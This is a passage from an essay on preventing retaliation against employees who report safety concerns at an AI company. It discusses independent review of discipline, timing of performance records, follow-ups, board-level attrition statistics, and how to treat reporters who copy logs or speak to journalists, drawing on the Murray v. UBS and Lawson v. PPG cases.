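Discipline can be retaliatory even if the person who makes the final decision knows nothing about the report. During Murray's trial, the jurors asked whether "UBS" meant only the final decision-maker or also people who had contributed informally, perhaps just by not fighting for him. The judge told them to consider whether anyone who knew about his complaint had affected the decision because of it. In the evaluation example, an executive who has never heard of the engineer's report might fire the engineer after reading a hostile review by one of the testers.

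Any firing, demotion or pay cut within a year of a report should therefore go to an independent reviewer before it takes effect. A year is long enough to include one round of performance reviews and bonuses. The reviewer should ask whether the company would have done the same if the employee had not reported anything. The best evidence is how it treated similar employees who had not. Suppose 20 such employees missed as many deadlines as the engineer. If the company fired 18 of them, firing the engineer fits its usual practice. If it fired two and helped the others improve, it will struggle to provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the engineer anyway.

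Layoffs need the same review. UBS says it fired Murray as part of a cost-cutting campaign that eliminated thousands of jobs, but that doesn't explain why the bank chose to cut his.

Managers should record performance concerns when they arise and tell the employee at the time. A note written before a report is hard to portray as retaliation for it, but five notes written in the two weeks after the report look like an attempt to build a case against the employee. In the evaluation example, the company passed the engineer over for promotion six weeks before the formal report. If it recorded its reasons then, it can more easily defend a later decision made on the same grounds. But if the engineer had already complained to a manager about the weak test, the missed promotion might itself be retaliation.

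Even early records need context. PPG put Lawson on his performance plan in the spring of 2017, and he said the orders to mistint the paint began that spring. A reviewer would need the exact dates and would also want to know whether the supervisor held the rest of the team to the same standards.

After closing a report, the company should keep checking on the reporter. OpenAI promises a follow-up only for certain kinds of concern, and does it after 30 to 45 days, which would often be too early to detect a poor annual review or a small bonus. Somebody outside the reporter's management line should talk to them after one month, six months and the next pay decision, and compare their pay, rating, duties and access with what they were before the report. The company can ask anonymous reporters how they are doing through the hotline, but can't check their answers against its records.

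The board can look for patterns that no single case would reveal. Suppose 10 per cent of all employees leave in a typical year, but 15 of the 50 people who submitted reports do. If reporters were no more likely to leave than anyone else, and their departures were independent, the chance of 15 or more leaving would be about 1 in 14,000. People who expect to lose their jobs may be more inclined to report, so this wouldn't prove retaliation, but the board should ask someone outside management to examine all 15 cases.

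### Reporters who copy files or speak to the press

Suppose the engineer worries that someone will delete the test log and, against company rules, copies it to a personal laptop before reporting. The law may protect the engineer for making the report but not for copying the log.

The company should ask how it would treat an employee who copied the same log for an unrelated reason, such as to work from home. If it would normally warn that employee and ask them to delete the file, it would have trouble defending a decision to fire the engineer. This test is easier to apply than asking whether the company would have fired the engineer without the report, because without the report the engineer would not have copied the log.

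The company can also fairly consider whether the engineer already had access to the log, whether the report needed it, how much else they took and who saw it. Copying one relevant log to an encrypted laptop is a minor breach, and the company can mostly fix it by securing its own copy and getting the engineer's back. If the engineer also took the model's weights and thousands of unrelated documents, the company could reasonably fire them even though the report was true. The assessor would still have to finish reviewing the report.

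How the company discovered the copying matters too. If a security system flags every large download, the company has a reason to investigate that is unrelated to the report. But if managers searched the engineer's laptop because of the report, the search may itself be retaliation. Many employees have broken some minor rule that only a search would reveal, so a company that searches only employees who file reports will find grounds to punish many of them.

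California law doesn't clearly protect employees who go to journalists, so a company there may be able to fire someone for giving one an interview. If that person had also made a protected internal report, the company might have to prove that it would have fired them for the interview alone. This would be difficult to prove if the company had tolerated other employees giving journalists flattering information without permission.

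The company can also be more lenient than the law requires. It should consider whether the employee tried the internal channel first, whether anyone answered, and what the employee revealed. Suppose the engineer waits four months for a reply and then tells a journalist only that the safety report misdescribes a test. This embarrasses the company but reveals no secret that would help an attacker, so a warning would be enough. If the engineer instead gives the journalist the model's instructions for making a pathogen, that endangers people, and the company could justifiably fire the engineer even if it had ignored the original report.
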